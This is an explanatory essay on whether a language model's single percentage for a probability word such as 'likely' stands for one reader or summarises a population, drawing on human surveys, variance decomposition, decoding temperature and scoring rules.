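# Whether a language model's single number for a vague word represents one reader or a population

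## A vague word, its readers and a model's number

A probability word is a word or phrase, such as "likely", "possible" or "almost certain", that states a chance without giving a number. Most readers can put a percentage on one when asked, but they don't all choose the same percentage. When asked what percentage "likely" means, a large language model usually gives a single figure, such as 80 percent, and often gives the same figure when asked again. That figure might represent something like one reader's opinion, or it might summarize many readers who disagree with one another.

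In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven probability words, giving each model each prompt ten times. The prompt asks for the probability that the event described by the word will happen, on a scale where 0 means it definitely will not, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will. The researchers defined the scale in the prompt because some models had reversed it in early trials. The model must answer with only a single integer. Neither a person nor a model could use this format to report that "likely" covers anything from 60 to 85.

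People tried to tie these words to numbers long before language models existed. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for American intelligence officers, Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. He proposed a chart with five bands between impossibility and certainty, in which "probable", with "likely" as a synonym, stood for 75 percent, give or take about 12. His colleagues never adopted it as a standard. The chart was a rule for writers and did not show how readers understand the words. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions.

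### Ten invented readers

Suppose ten people each give one percentage for "likely", and their answers, in order, are 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 80, 80, 80 and 90. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but they are plausible, since *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces a survey in which the median for the same word is 70.

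The share of readers who give each number is the reader distribution. Here three readers in ten give 80, two give 60, and 50, 55, 65, 70 and 90 have one reader each. There are several ways to boil this down to a point estimate, which is a single number for the word:

- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of readers: 690 / 10 = 69.
- The median is the value with half of the readers on either side. With an even number of readers it lies midway between the two in the middle, so (65 + 70) / 2 = 67.5.
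- The mode is the number that more readers give than any other: 80.

Nobody in the group answered 69 or 67.5, and some survey forms wouldn't have allowed either answer. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) had 94 people choose from a scale of 0 to 100 in steps of 5, which includes neither number. Three of the ten people in the group did give the mode, but six of the other seven put "likely" lower.

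The summaries also differ in how they shift when one reader changes their answer. If the reader at 90 moves to 100, the mean rises to 70 and the median and mode stay the same. If instead one of the readers at 80 moves to 60, the mean drops to 67, the median to 62.5, and the mode from 80 to 60. The mode drops so far partly because there are only ten readers; in a large survey, one person rarely determines the mode. All three summaries are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what the number is for.

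None of them shows how far apart the readers are. Ten people who all answered 69 would have the same mean as the invented group. A common measure of spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which is roughly the width of the middle half of the answers. In the invented group, the lower five readers have a median of 60 and the upper five a median of 80, so the range is 20 points, compared with zero for the ten people who all answered 69.

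### How a model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a single digit. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. If the prompt calls for a bare integer, tokens such as "70", "75" and "80" should get most of the probability. The model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible numerical answer to one prompt, but the user sees only the answer that the decoding rule picks.

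The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. Other rules draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* is raised to the power 1/*T*, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values shift probability towards the most probable token, while higher values make the distribution more even. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches one, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

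Suppose a model writes each number as a single token, and its answer distribution for "likely" exactly matches the distribution of the ten readers' answers. The chance of each answer then depends on the decoding rule as follows.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 50% | 21% | 100% |
| 60 | 20% | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| 50, 55, 65, 70 and 90 (each) | 10% | 6% | 12% | 0% |

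Under greedy decoding this model outputs 80 every time, so it appears to represent a single fixed opinion, even though its distribution exactly matches the ten people's differing answers. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces that distribution, given enough draws, with an average of 69. The average is about 71.7 at temperature 0.5 and about 67.9 at temperature 2, so temperature changes the centre of the answers as well as their spread.

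A real model's distribution may not look like this, and seeing it takes some work. According to Belem and colleagues, OpenAI's models in 2024, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, encoded every integer from 0 to 100 as a single token, and the company's API returned the probabilities of the twenty most likely tokens, so one request revealed most of the answer distribution. Some of the probability went to things other than numbers. For GPT-4, this tended to coincide with words like "Given" and "The", which suggests the start of a sentence rather than the number the prompt had asked for.

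Open models such as Gemma 2B and OLMo 7B wrote their numbers digit by digit, so the probability of "8" as the first digit includes every answer from 80 to 89 as well as the answer 8. To isolate a number, the researchers took the probability that the model writes it and subtracted the probability that the model writes it followed by another digit. If "8" has a probability of 0.50 as the first digit and the answers 80 to 89 account for 0.48, the answer 8 has a probability of 0.02. Covering the whole scale took 101 runs of the model for each prompt. Some models, including Gemini, disclosed no probabilities, so the researchers could only have estimated them by repeating each prompt and counting the replies. A reliable count would have taken thousands of requests, which they could not afford, so they used one greedy answer per prompt.

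Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they also sample that reasoning token by token. The probabilities when the model writes the number are therefore conditional on the reasoning it has just written, and different reasoning might have led to a different number. The answer distribution for the prompt is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, and the practical way to estimate it is to repeat the request.

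Control over the decoding rule has also shrunk. Chat products do not let users set the temperature, so Petridis and colleagues left every model at its provider's default, even though defaults differ between providers. Programmers used to have more freedom, but some newer models restrict them too. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user requested a temperature of 0.1 and got an error saying that the model accepts only the default of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, written for customers who use models through its service, likewise lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Outsiders therefore cannot simply rerun the greedy experiments of 2024 on models like these and have to use the default settings.

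### One reader or many

The model's number can be interpreted in two ways. The model may be an eleventh reader, in which case its 80 is one more opinion about "likely" and gives no more information about the other ten readers than any one of their answers does. Or the number may be a mean, a mode or some less well-defined summary of how the many people whose writing went into the model's training understand the word.

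Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, leans towards the view that the number summarizes a population. In his example, a model uses "likely" for an 80 percent chance, while a human reader takes it to mean closer to 65 percent. He suggests that models may be averaging over conflicting usages in their training text, but reports no test of this. The research behind the article also concerns older models. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared people with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which matched human estimates for some probability words but not others.

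A single reply doesn't show whether a model's number represents one reader or the population. If a model answers 70 for the invented group's word, that could be the sixth reader's opinion, the mean of 69 rounded to the nearest five, or the median of 67.5 rounded up. An answer of 80 could be the mode or the opinion of any one of three readers.

The wording of the experiments also does little to settle whether a model's number represents one reader or a population. Belem and colleagues showed people and models sentences in which a named speaker believes it is likely, or doubtful, that something is so, and asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. The instructions call for a judgement "in your opinion", as one would ask a single reader. But the researchers scored each reply by the share of the 94 people who had given the same number, so they compared it with the whole group. This is a sensible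 way to measure agreement, but it leaves the question open, and the researchers themselves ask whose opinions such a model simulates.

People's answers vary for two reasons. Between-reader spread arises because different people use the word differently. The ten invented readers can show only this kind, since each of them answered once. Within-reader spread occurs within one person. The reader who said 70, for example, might accept anything from 60 to 80, or might say 75 next week. Now suppose that a model at its default temperature answers the same prompt five times, with 75, 80, 75, 70 and 75. Its answers could resemble either kind of spread, or neither, and reflect little beyond the temperature that the provider chose.

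A lack of variation is just as hard to interpret. Greedy decoding returns the same answer whatever the underlying distribution, so identical replies are uninformative. With sampling at temperature 1, the model that copies the ten readers would produce ten 80s in a row only about six times in a million attempts, so such a run practically rules out that model. But a model that puts 95 percent of its probability on one number would also give that number ten times in a row in about 60 percent of attempts. Ten requests are therefore enough to distinguish a spread like the readers' from a nearly constant answer, but far too few to show what, if anything, lies in the remaining 5 percent.

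Some published spreads measure other kinds of variation. The shaded band that Petridis and colleagues draw around the average model's answers shows the variation among 19 models. Belem and colleagues made their greedy histograms by placing each word in 60 statements, on subjects such as a boss's blue car or a round of layoffs, and recording one answer for each. The width of these histograms shows how much a model's number varies with the statement. A model could have a wide histogram and still give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

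## How much readers disagree, and what the disagreement consists of

A model can represent a population of readers only if their answers follow a pattern that holds from one survey to the next. For most probability words, the centre of the answers stays fairly steady. The spread is harder to interpret because most surveys ask each person about each word only once, and a single answer depends on the person's usual meaning, the context, which of several acceptable numbers they happened to pick, and sometimes a mistake.

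### The main surveys

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated the average answers for 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in format, instructions and context, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought they might be steady enough to support a standard code. They also surveyed science writers and archived the data as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 2006). Of the 637 members of the National Association of Science Writers, 238 replied. Each gave a percentage for every expression, then guessed the lower and upper limits that their readers would set.

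Survey averages can be stable even when readers disagree a lot, so measuring the disagreement requires the individual answers. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 13 points. The average of 100 answers then has a standard error of only 1.3 points, so the averages of two surveys of 100 people would nearly always be within four points of each other, even though any two people in them might differ by 20.

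*Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates, reached through social media. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski) describes a much larger online quiz, and *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) gives summary statistics for the quiz's 5,174 respondents, with no outliers removed. The table compares the two surveys. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean.

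| Word | Median, 123 readers | Middle half, 123 readers | Median, 5,174 readers | Standard deviation, 5,174 readers | Middle 80 percent, 5,174 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 70 | 65–75 | 75 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 70 | 60–75 | 75 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 | 50 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 10–30 | 20 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Improbable | 10 | 5–22.5 | 10 | 11.6 | 1–30 |

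The medians agree to within five points. For "likely", at least a tenth of the larger group answered 60 or less, and at least a tenth answered 85 or more. Collins's *How likely is "likely"?* reports a similar spread in a *Harvard Business Review* survey, where 90 percent of answers for "likely" fell between 55 and 90.

Neither survey sampled the general public. Most of Kucharski's respondents were British or American native speakers of English, and many were highly educated. But demographic differences within his sample were small. He reports that Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times as high as British respondents', or roughly two percentage points higher for a word like "likely". Most of the disagreement is therefore between people of the same nationality, age and education.

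The larger survey can also be used to test a rule of thumb for modifiers that Mosteller and Youtz proposed in 1990. They found that adding "very" to a word roughly halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale, and that adding a negation such as "un-" puts it about that same halved distance from the opposite end. The quiz respondents' mean for "likely" was 72.6, which is 27.4 points short of 100, so the rule predicts 86.3 for an intensified version. Their mean for "highly likely" was 85.3. For "improbable" the rule predicts 14.3, and the mean was 13.4. The rule is less accurate for "unlikely", where it predicts 13.7 and the mean was 19. Even so, the close matches in 2026 suggest that the averages reflect something durable in English.

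Estimates also depend on the sample and setting. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), had 924 people, just over half of them Australian, read sentences from American intelligence reports and estimate the chance that the writers had in mind. The average best estimate for "likely" was 73, close to the quiz result. Wintle and colleagues compare this with an average of 54 in an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, in which people read sentences from climate reports. The two studies differed in their participants, their subject matter and the official number ranges that some participants could consult, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

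A 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues relates verbal expressions to numbers across many studies. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used it to assign each word a band: 20 to 30 percent for "unlikely", 40 to 55 for "possible", 55 to 70 for "likely" and 70 to 80 for "quite likely". They needed exactly one word for each level of confidence, so the bands do not overlap and their widths don't measure how much readers disagree. The quiz's median for "likely" was 75, which is above the top of the band for that word.

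### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Variance is the more convenient measure here because the variances from independent sources add up:

total variance = between-reader variance + context variance + within-reader variance

Two hypothetical readers each say what "likely" means when a doctor uses it about a headache and about a stroke. They answer both questions twice, a week apart.

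| | Headache, week 1 | Headache, week 2 | Stroke, week 1 | Stroke, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 55 | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| Reader B | 75 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

The mean of the eight answers is 75, and their squared distances from it add up to 1,200, so the total variance is 1,200 / 8 = 150. Reader A averages 65 and reader B averages 85, both 10 points from the overall mean, so the between-reader variance is 100. The headache answers average 70 and the stroke answers average 80, both 5 points from the overall mean, so the context variance is 25. Each answer is 5 points from its reader's average for that illness, so the within-reader variance is also 25. These three parts add up to the total variance of 150.

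The standard deviation is about 12, similar to those in the table above. Two thirds of the variance comes from lasting differences between readers. Suppose a survey had asked each reader once, about the headache only. The expected variance across a large group of such readers would be 100 + 25 = 125, and no one could tell from the data that a fifth of it came from changes in each reader's own answers from week to week.

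Real readers' numbers can vary for reasons the formula leaves out. If the stroke raised reader B's numbers but not reader A's, the formula would need a fourth term for differences in how readers respond to context. Mistakes also add variance, and a one-off survey can't separate them from the other sources.

Few experiments have measured these parts separately. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a 1988 experiment that came close, although it went from probabilities to words. Twenty people saw chance displays for 11 different probabilities, on several occasions, and described them in their own words, producing 111 different phrases. The researchers looked at the range of probabilities to which each person applied each phrase. In about half of the cases, the variance within a person was larger than the variance between people. If the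 two variances were equal for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz, the standard deviation between readers would be about 7 points instead of 10. Nobody has shown that they are equal there, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a survey's whole spread as disagreement between people.

Readers can disagree about the numbers that phrases stand for and still largely agree on the order of the phrases. Later papers cite a 1985 study of consistency by Budescu and Wallsten as evidence of both. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite it among studies showing that individuals translate words into numbers imprecisely and that different people do so inconsistently. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, cite it for the finding that people are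 fairly consistent about the order. For example, two readers who put "likely" at 65 and 80 would still both place it above "about even" and below "almost certain".

### One reader's range of acceptable numbers

Even a single reader takes a vague word to cover a range of probabilities. Psychologists describe this range with a membership function, which scores how well the word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a perfect example).

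Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986 that they could measure such functions for individual people. Participants looked at pairs of spinners (wheels of chance divided into sectors) and judged which one the word described better, and by how much. In a simpler method, the person sees one probability at a time and rates how well the word describes it. To draw the function, a researcher plots each probability on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis, then joins the points.

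Suppose a reader gives "likely" a score of 0.2 at 50 percent, 0.5 at 60, 0.8 at 70, 1 at 80 and 0.5 at 90, with 0 at the other multiples of ten. The curve climbs slowly, peaks at 80 and falls off quickly. This reader accepts anything from 50 to 90 to some degree, but only 70 and 80 if "likely" has to score at least 0.8. Asked for one number, the reader could give the peak, 80. Another option is the average of the probabilities weighted by their scores:

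(0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 + 1 × 80 + 0.5 × 90) / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.5) = 221 / 3 ≈ 73.7

Using the same weights, the standard deviation around that average is about 11 points, which is as large as the spread among the quiz respondents, even though the scores come from a single person. The scores are not probabilities, however. They add up to 3 in this example, and a reader who gives 60 percent a score of 0.5 will not necessarily answer 60 half of the time, and might answer 80 every week for a year.

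Asking someone for a number twice is a poor test of how vague a word is to them. Wallsten and Budescu assume that people think in ranges and narrow them to a point when a task requires one. Someone can therefore give the same number both times and still have a wide range in mind. If the number changes, the cause may be vagueness or simple error, and repeating the question does not show which.

Most measured membership functions have one peak, and many are lopsided. A sizeable minority only rise or only fall, typically for words near the ends of the scale. Very few are narrow with high scores throughout, and those are mostly for expressions such as "tossup". The functions also predict behaviour in other tasks. In one experiment, people picked the larger of two probabilities, given as words or numbers, as fast as they could. A model that used membership functions predicted their reaction times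 70 percent better than a similar model without them, which is evidence that people don't just invent the ranges to please a researcher.

Researchers can also ask people for a word's lower and upper limits. When Wallsten and colleagues did this in 1986, the typical person's range was about 10 points for "almost impossible" and "almost certain", and over 50 points for "possible". Wintle and colleagues asked for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum, and drew a triangle through them as a rough membership function. For someone who answers 60, 75 and 90, the triangle peaks at 75 and gives 70 a membership of two thirds. This method takes three questions per word, but it forces everyone's function into a triangle.

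### What context adds

The clearest measurements of how context changes the reading of a word come from studies of what doctors say. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), asked 810 people in France to imagine their doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise from deafness. Participants rated how well each multiple of 10 percent matched what the doctor thought. The peak of each person's ratings averaged 59 percent for insomnia and 67 percent for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so a difference in how often they occur does not explain the gap. The researchers excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news.

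The severity of a condition may change why readers think a doctor says "possibly". In one study, 17 percent of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60 percent thought so about deafness, and those who suspected tact gave higher numbers. The 295 people who thought the doctor was simply uncertain in both cases had average peaks of 57 and 56, so severity made almost no difference to how they read the word.

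The effect of context is real but small compared with the disagreement between people. The standard deviation of the individual peaks was 33 points for insomnia and 32 for deafness. An 8-point gap between two contexts adds a variance of 16 to the roughly 1,060 among people within each context, so it accounts for about 1.5 percent of the total variance.

Other contexts may matter more, and readers also take account of who is speaking. Henrion and Druzdzel note that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon", and that people assume a wider range when they interpret someone else's phrase than when they explain their own. The wording of a survey question may therefore affect the answers. Wintle and colleagues asked what a report's authors meant by a word, and separately what the word meant "to you" with no sentence around it. The average for "unlikely" was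 29 in the reports and 22 on its own, while the averages for "likely" were close, at 73 and 75.

How people use "likely" also depends on the kind of outcome. The 70 or 75 percent in the surveys applies to events that either happen or don't. When people talk about amounts, they seem to use "likely" for the central, typical values, however improbable any one of them is. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) told 220 people about a planned road with a middle cost estimate of £110 million and showed some of them a bell curve of the possible costs. Those asked to complete a sentence about the "likely" costs chose a range of about £87 million to £132 million on average, which covers only about half of the probability under the curve. Another group, asked for the "most likely" costs, chose a range of almost the same width.

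### The trouble with "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" as an exception to their steady averages because its meaning varied distinctly between people. Taken literally, the word only rules out impossibility, so even a 1 percent chance qualifies, and a reader with this sense in mind may answer close to 0. The other common sense suggests a middling chance, near 50 percent. Averaging the answers of both kinds of reader can produce a number that fits neither.

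According to Teigen and colleagues, people who translate "possible" into a number usually choose around 50 percent, but people who choose an outcome to call possible often pick an extreme one. When participants saw a chart of batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, they thought "possible" fit 3.5 hours best, although hardly any of the batteries lasted that long.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants must have placed their peaks towards both ends of the scale, including the top, because the standard deviation was 32 or 33 points. Peaks scattered evenly from 10 to 100 percent would give only about 29, and a group split equally between 5 and 50 would give 22.5. Readers therefore don't divide simply into one group near 0 and another near 50. Tact explains some of the high answers, but the people who thought that the doctor was merely uncertain about both illnesses varied just as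 much.

Some of the split is also within individual readers. Wallsten and colleagues found a typical range of over 50 points for "possible", which would be very odd if each person held just one narrow sense. Many readers apparently accept both senses and settle on one when they have to give a number. The same reader could then answer 5 in one conversation and 50 in another. This is within-reader or context variance, even though the survey results would look like two camps.

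Phrases with "may", "might" and "could" seem to show a milder version of this. In Kucharski's quiz, "could happen" had a median of 40 and a standard deviation of 18, with the middle 80 percent of answers running from 15 to 60. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases, with a standard deviation of 20.5.

### Negative words

People seem to disagree more about negative phrases than positive ones. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, the best estimates had a standard deviation of 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely", and 21.1 for "very unlikely" and 12.9 for "very likely". An earlier study by Smithson and colleagues, which they cite, also found less consensus on negative phrases. One explanation Wintle and colleagues consider is that "likely" directs attention to reasons why something would happen, whereas "unlikely" directs attention to its absence without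 naming what would happen instead. They also suggest that people get more practice with likely events, since they notice things that happen more than things that don't.

Kucharski's quiz barely shows the effect. The standard deviation was 11.3 for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", and it was slightly smaller for "improbable" than for "probable". Fagen-Ulmschneider's results are mixed. The middle half of the answers covered twice as wide a range for "unlikely" as for "likely", but only a third as wide a range for "highly unlikely" as for "highly likely".

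Misreading may explain part of the wider spread that Wintle and colleagues found for negative words. Someone who skims over the "un-" and answers 80 instead of 20 adds far more variance than someone who honestly disagrees by 10 points. Starting from the quiz's standard deviation of about 11, roughly 9 percent of people would have to make this mistake to reach the 20.7 that Wintle and colleagues report. That is a lot of misreaders, and there is no direct evidence of so many, but fewer could still widen the spread. The words' positions on the scale can't explain the difference. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that negative expressions generally lie further from 50 percent than their positive counterparts, which leaves less room for answers on one side and should make negative words look more precise.

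### How much of the spread is noise

A sceptic could extend this to every word. If respondents round their answers, misread the question or stop paying attention, the distribution of their answers partly reflects how people fill in surveys, and a model that failed to reproduce it might still understand the words.

Rounding is common but adds little to the overall spread. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, 86 percent of the answers ended in 0 or 5, and a fifth of Kucharski's respondents rounded every number they gave. Rounding to the nearest ten adds about 8 to the variance of a smooth distribution, and rounding to the nearest five adds about 2, while the variance for "likely" in the quiz was 106. Rounding does distort the typical answer, since 75 or 80 may be the mode only because people avoid numbers like 77. It also matters more for very low probabilities, where the difference between 1 and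 5 is large.

A few misread questions can inflate the spread much more. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* lists a spread of 17 points for "almost no chance" in Fagen-Ulmschneider's data, although the median was 2 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 5. About four people out of 123 answering 95 would be enough to produce that figure. In *CAPphrase* (2026), which documents his data, Kucharski gives the example of someone who reads "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". In his own analysis, he removed every answer more than four standard deviations from the mean for its phrase. By Thimons's figures, that rule would remove an 80 for "unlikely" but could remove no answer for "realistic possibility", because four standard deviations in either direction go past both ends of the scale. The interquartile range is safer for comparing words,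 since a handful of extreme answers hardly affects it.

Some answers of 50 may not be estimates, because people sometimes choose 50 to express that they have no idea. Researchers call this a "fifty-fifty blip". Among 1,202 people who passed an attention check, Mandel and Irwin found that it happened more when the forecast used only words than when it included numbers. It is a particular problem for "possible", because answers of 50 could come both from readers who mean a middling chance and from readers who have no idea.

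The answers for "about even" give a rough idea of the general noise level. The same 5,174 people rated it in the same quiz, and nearly all answered 50. The variance was 14, about 13 percent of the variance for "likely" and 3 percent of that for "realistic possibility". If carelessness caused most of the spread for "likely", it should have scattered these answers too. The comparison is imperfect because "about even" practically contains its own number, and people may hesitate more over words that don't.

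Wintle and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. One group saw the official range in brackets after each word, and 82 percent of its best estimates fell within that range, compared with 59 percent in the group that saw only the words. Estimates in the first group also varied less from person to person. Inattentive participants would have ignored the brackets, so a good part of the usual spread must arise because the words alone allow different interpretations. The other 18 percent of that group's estimates fell outside the range, either because participants made mistakes or because they thought the writer meant something else.

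Noise is harder to separate from vagueness within a single reader. The AI model Claude Fable 5 produced *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an unreviewed analysis of the quiz, without human direction. In that analysis, people's choices between two phrases matched their own numbers 99 percent of the time when those numbers were more than 40 points apart, but only 73 percent when they were within 5 points. Careless respondents would contradict their own numbers however far apart the numbers were. If each phrase instead covers a range for a reader, and the ranges overlap, contradictions would cluster among near-synonyms, as they do here, but small random errors would produce the same pattern.

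## What one number can stand for

Even if a researcher knew the exact distribution of readers' answers for "likely", a model's answer of 80 would have at least seven possible interpretations. The table applies each of them to the ten invented readers, who answered 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 80, 80, 80 and 90.

| What the number stands for | Definition | Value for the ten readers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the answers divided by the number of readers | 69 |
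| Median | A number with no more than half of the readers below it and no more than half above it | Anything from 65 to 70, by convention 67.5 |
| Typical answer (mode) | The number that more readers give than any other | 80 |
| Typical reader | The answer of the real person whose numbers across many words lie closest to everyone else's | Unknown, since these readers rated only one word |
| Random reader | The answer of a person drawn by lot | 80 with probability 0.3, 60 with probability 0.2, and the other five numbers with probability 0.1 each |
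| Coordinating number | The number that lies closest, on average, to what speakers have in mind when they use the word | Unknown without data on speakers |
| Meaning in the language | What the word conveys in English, whatever readers report | Perhaps not a single number |

The mean and the median describe the group and may not match any one reader's answer. The answer of a typical or randomly chosen reader is always one that a real reader gave. The coordinating number and the word's meaning in the language depend on facts that a survey of readers doesn't collect.

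### How the error measure picks the number

A standard way to choose between the mean, the median and the mode is to decide how heavily to penalize each error, then find the number with the lowest average penalty. Here, *x* is that number and *y* is a reader's own answer.

Suppose first that the cost is the squared error, (*x* − *y*)², so that large misses weigh most. For any group of readers,

average squared error = variance of the readers' answers + (*x* − mean)²

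The average squared error of an answer *x* is the variance of the readers' answers plus the squared distance between *x* and their mean. The variance doesn't depend on *x*, so the mean always has the lowest average squared error. The ten readers' answers have a mean of 69 and a variance of 154, so the average squared error is 154 for an answer of 69 and 154 + 11² = 275 for an answer of 80.

With the absolute error, |*x* − *y*|, a miss of 20 points counts twice as much as a miss of 10. Raising *x* slightly moves it closer to every reader's number above it and the same amount farther from all the others. This lowers the average error as long as more than half of the readers' numbers are above *x*, so the median minimizes the average error. For the ten readers, every number from 65 to 70 has an average absolute error of 11 points.

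If only an exact match counts, and a miss by 5 points is as bad as a miss by 50, then the score for *x* is the share of readers who said *x*, so the best answer is the mode.

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Share of readers matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5 (median) | 156.25 | 11 | 0 |
| 69 (mean) | 154 | 11 | 0 |
| 70 | 155 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 80 (mode) | 275 | 13 | 0.30 |
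| A random reader's answer | 308 | 14 | 0.18 |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general theory of how the best answer depends on the penalty for error, including penalties that are larger on one side than the other. If the penalty for an answer below a reader's number is three times the penalty for one the same distance above it, the best answer is the 75th percentile. For the ten readers that is 80, the same as the mode. Two different penalties can therefore lead to the same answer, and someone who sees only the 80 can't tell which of them, if either, produced it.

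The mode is the most fragile of the three summaries because it depends on what counts as a match. If a match means being within 5 points of a reader's number, 80 matches three of the ten readers, while 60, 65, 75 and 85 each match four. If it means being within 10 points, the best answer is 70, which matches seven readers. A survey form that offers only multiples of 5 partly determines what counts as a match, since someone who would have said 78 has to tick 75 or 80.

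Gneiting uses a simulation to show that a well-informed forecaster can score worse than one who always gives the same number when nobody specifies the error measure. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. The first, an expert, knows the exact process that generates the price and always gives the true mean. The second always says 5, and the third always says 0.05. By squared error, the expert wins easily. By absolute error, the third forecaster does slightly better, at 0.96 against the expert's 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the expert gave the mean. A fourth forecaster, who has the expert's knowledge and learns the error measure in advance, gets the absolute error down to 0.86.

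Surveys of probability words rarely specify an error measure. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who warn that if forecasters are asked for a "best prediction" without a definition of "best", some may report a mean and others a median or a mode. The same could happen when someone asks what percentage "likely" means. Two people who accept the same range of numbers for the word might answer 80 and 74, because one gives the peak of the range and the other its average, and a survey would record this as a disagreement about the word.

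### High agreement without any variety

Belem and colleagues scored models and people by proportional agreement, which applies the exact-match rule to a distribution of readers' answers. An agent that always answers *k* scores *p*ₖ, the share of readers who answer *k*. The highest possible score is the share of readers who gave the most common answer, which is 0.30 for the ten readers.

Now replace the agent with a reader drawn at random. This reader answers *k* with probability *p*ₖ and then scores *p*ₖ, so the expected score is the sum of the squared shares:

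0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.18

The calculation treats the ten readers as a large population with the same shares. In a group of exactly ten, where readers could not be paired with themselves, the score would be only 8/90, or about 0.09.

A random reader can never score higher than the mode on this measure. No share is larger than the largest share, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum of the squared shares (the random reader's score) is at most the largest share (the mode's score). The two scores are equal only if every answer that anyone gives is equally common.

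An agent that always answers 80 therefore scores higher than seven of the ten readers and ties with the other three, although its answers never vary as the group's do. Even an agent that always answers 60 scores 0.20, which is above the average for the group's members. An agent that always gives the same popular answer can easily agree with a group more than the group's members do.

The data from real people have the same pattern. In Belem and colleagues' study, the most common human answer for each expression scored an average of 27.6 percent over 14 expressions, while individual people's answers averaged 17.6 percent. Several models scored between these two figures. This is good evidence that their answers were popular, but no evidence that they resembled a population, because a perfect imitation of the population would have scored about 17.6 percent.

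Belem and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalises any departure from the mode, and they also compared whole histograms using the Wasserstein distance. This is how far answers must move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For an agent that gives only one number, it equals the average absolute error, which is 13 for an agent that always answers 80 and 11 for one that always answers 69. An agent that draws its answers at random from the ten readers' distribution would have a distance of zero, given enough draws. But that agent has the worst squared and absolute errors in the table above, because its own variation adds to the readers'. Its squared error is 2 × 154 = 308, twice the variance of the readers' answers.

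Their other main measure is the absolute difference between the average of an agent's answers for a word and the average of the human answers. They call it mean absolute error, but because it compares averages, an agent does best on it by matching the mean, not the median. An agent that always answers 80 gets the best possible proportional agreement with the ten readers but misses their mean by 11 points. One that always answers 70 misses the mean by only 1 point but has a proportional agreement of 0.10. No fixed answer is best on both measures, so a model's rank can depend on which one a researcher looks at first.

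### A vocabulary that belongs to nobody

So far each reader has rated one word. With several words, one can ask whether a model's numbers fit together as one person's would.

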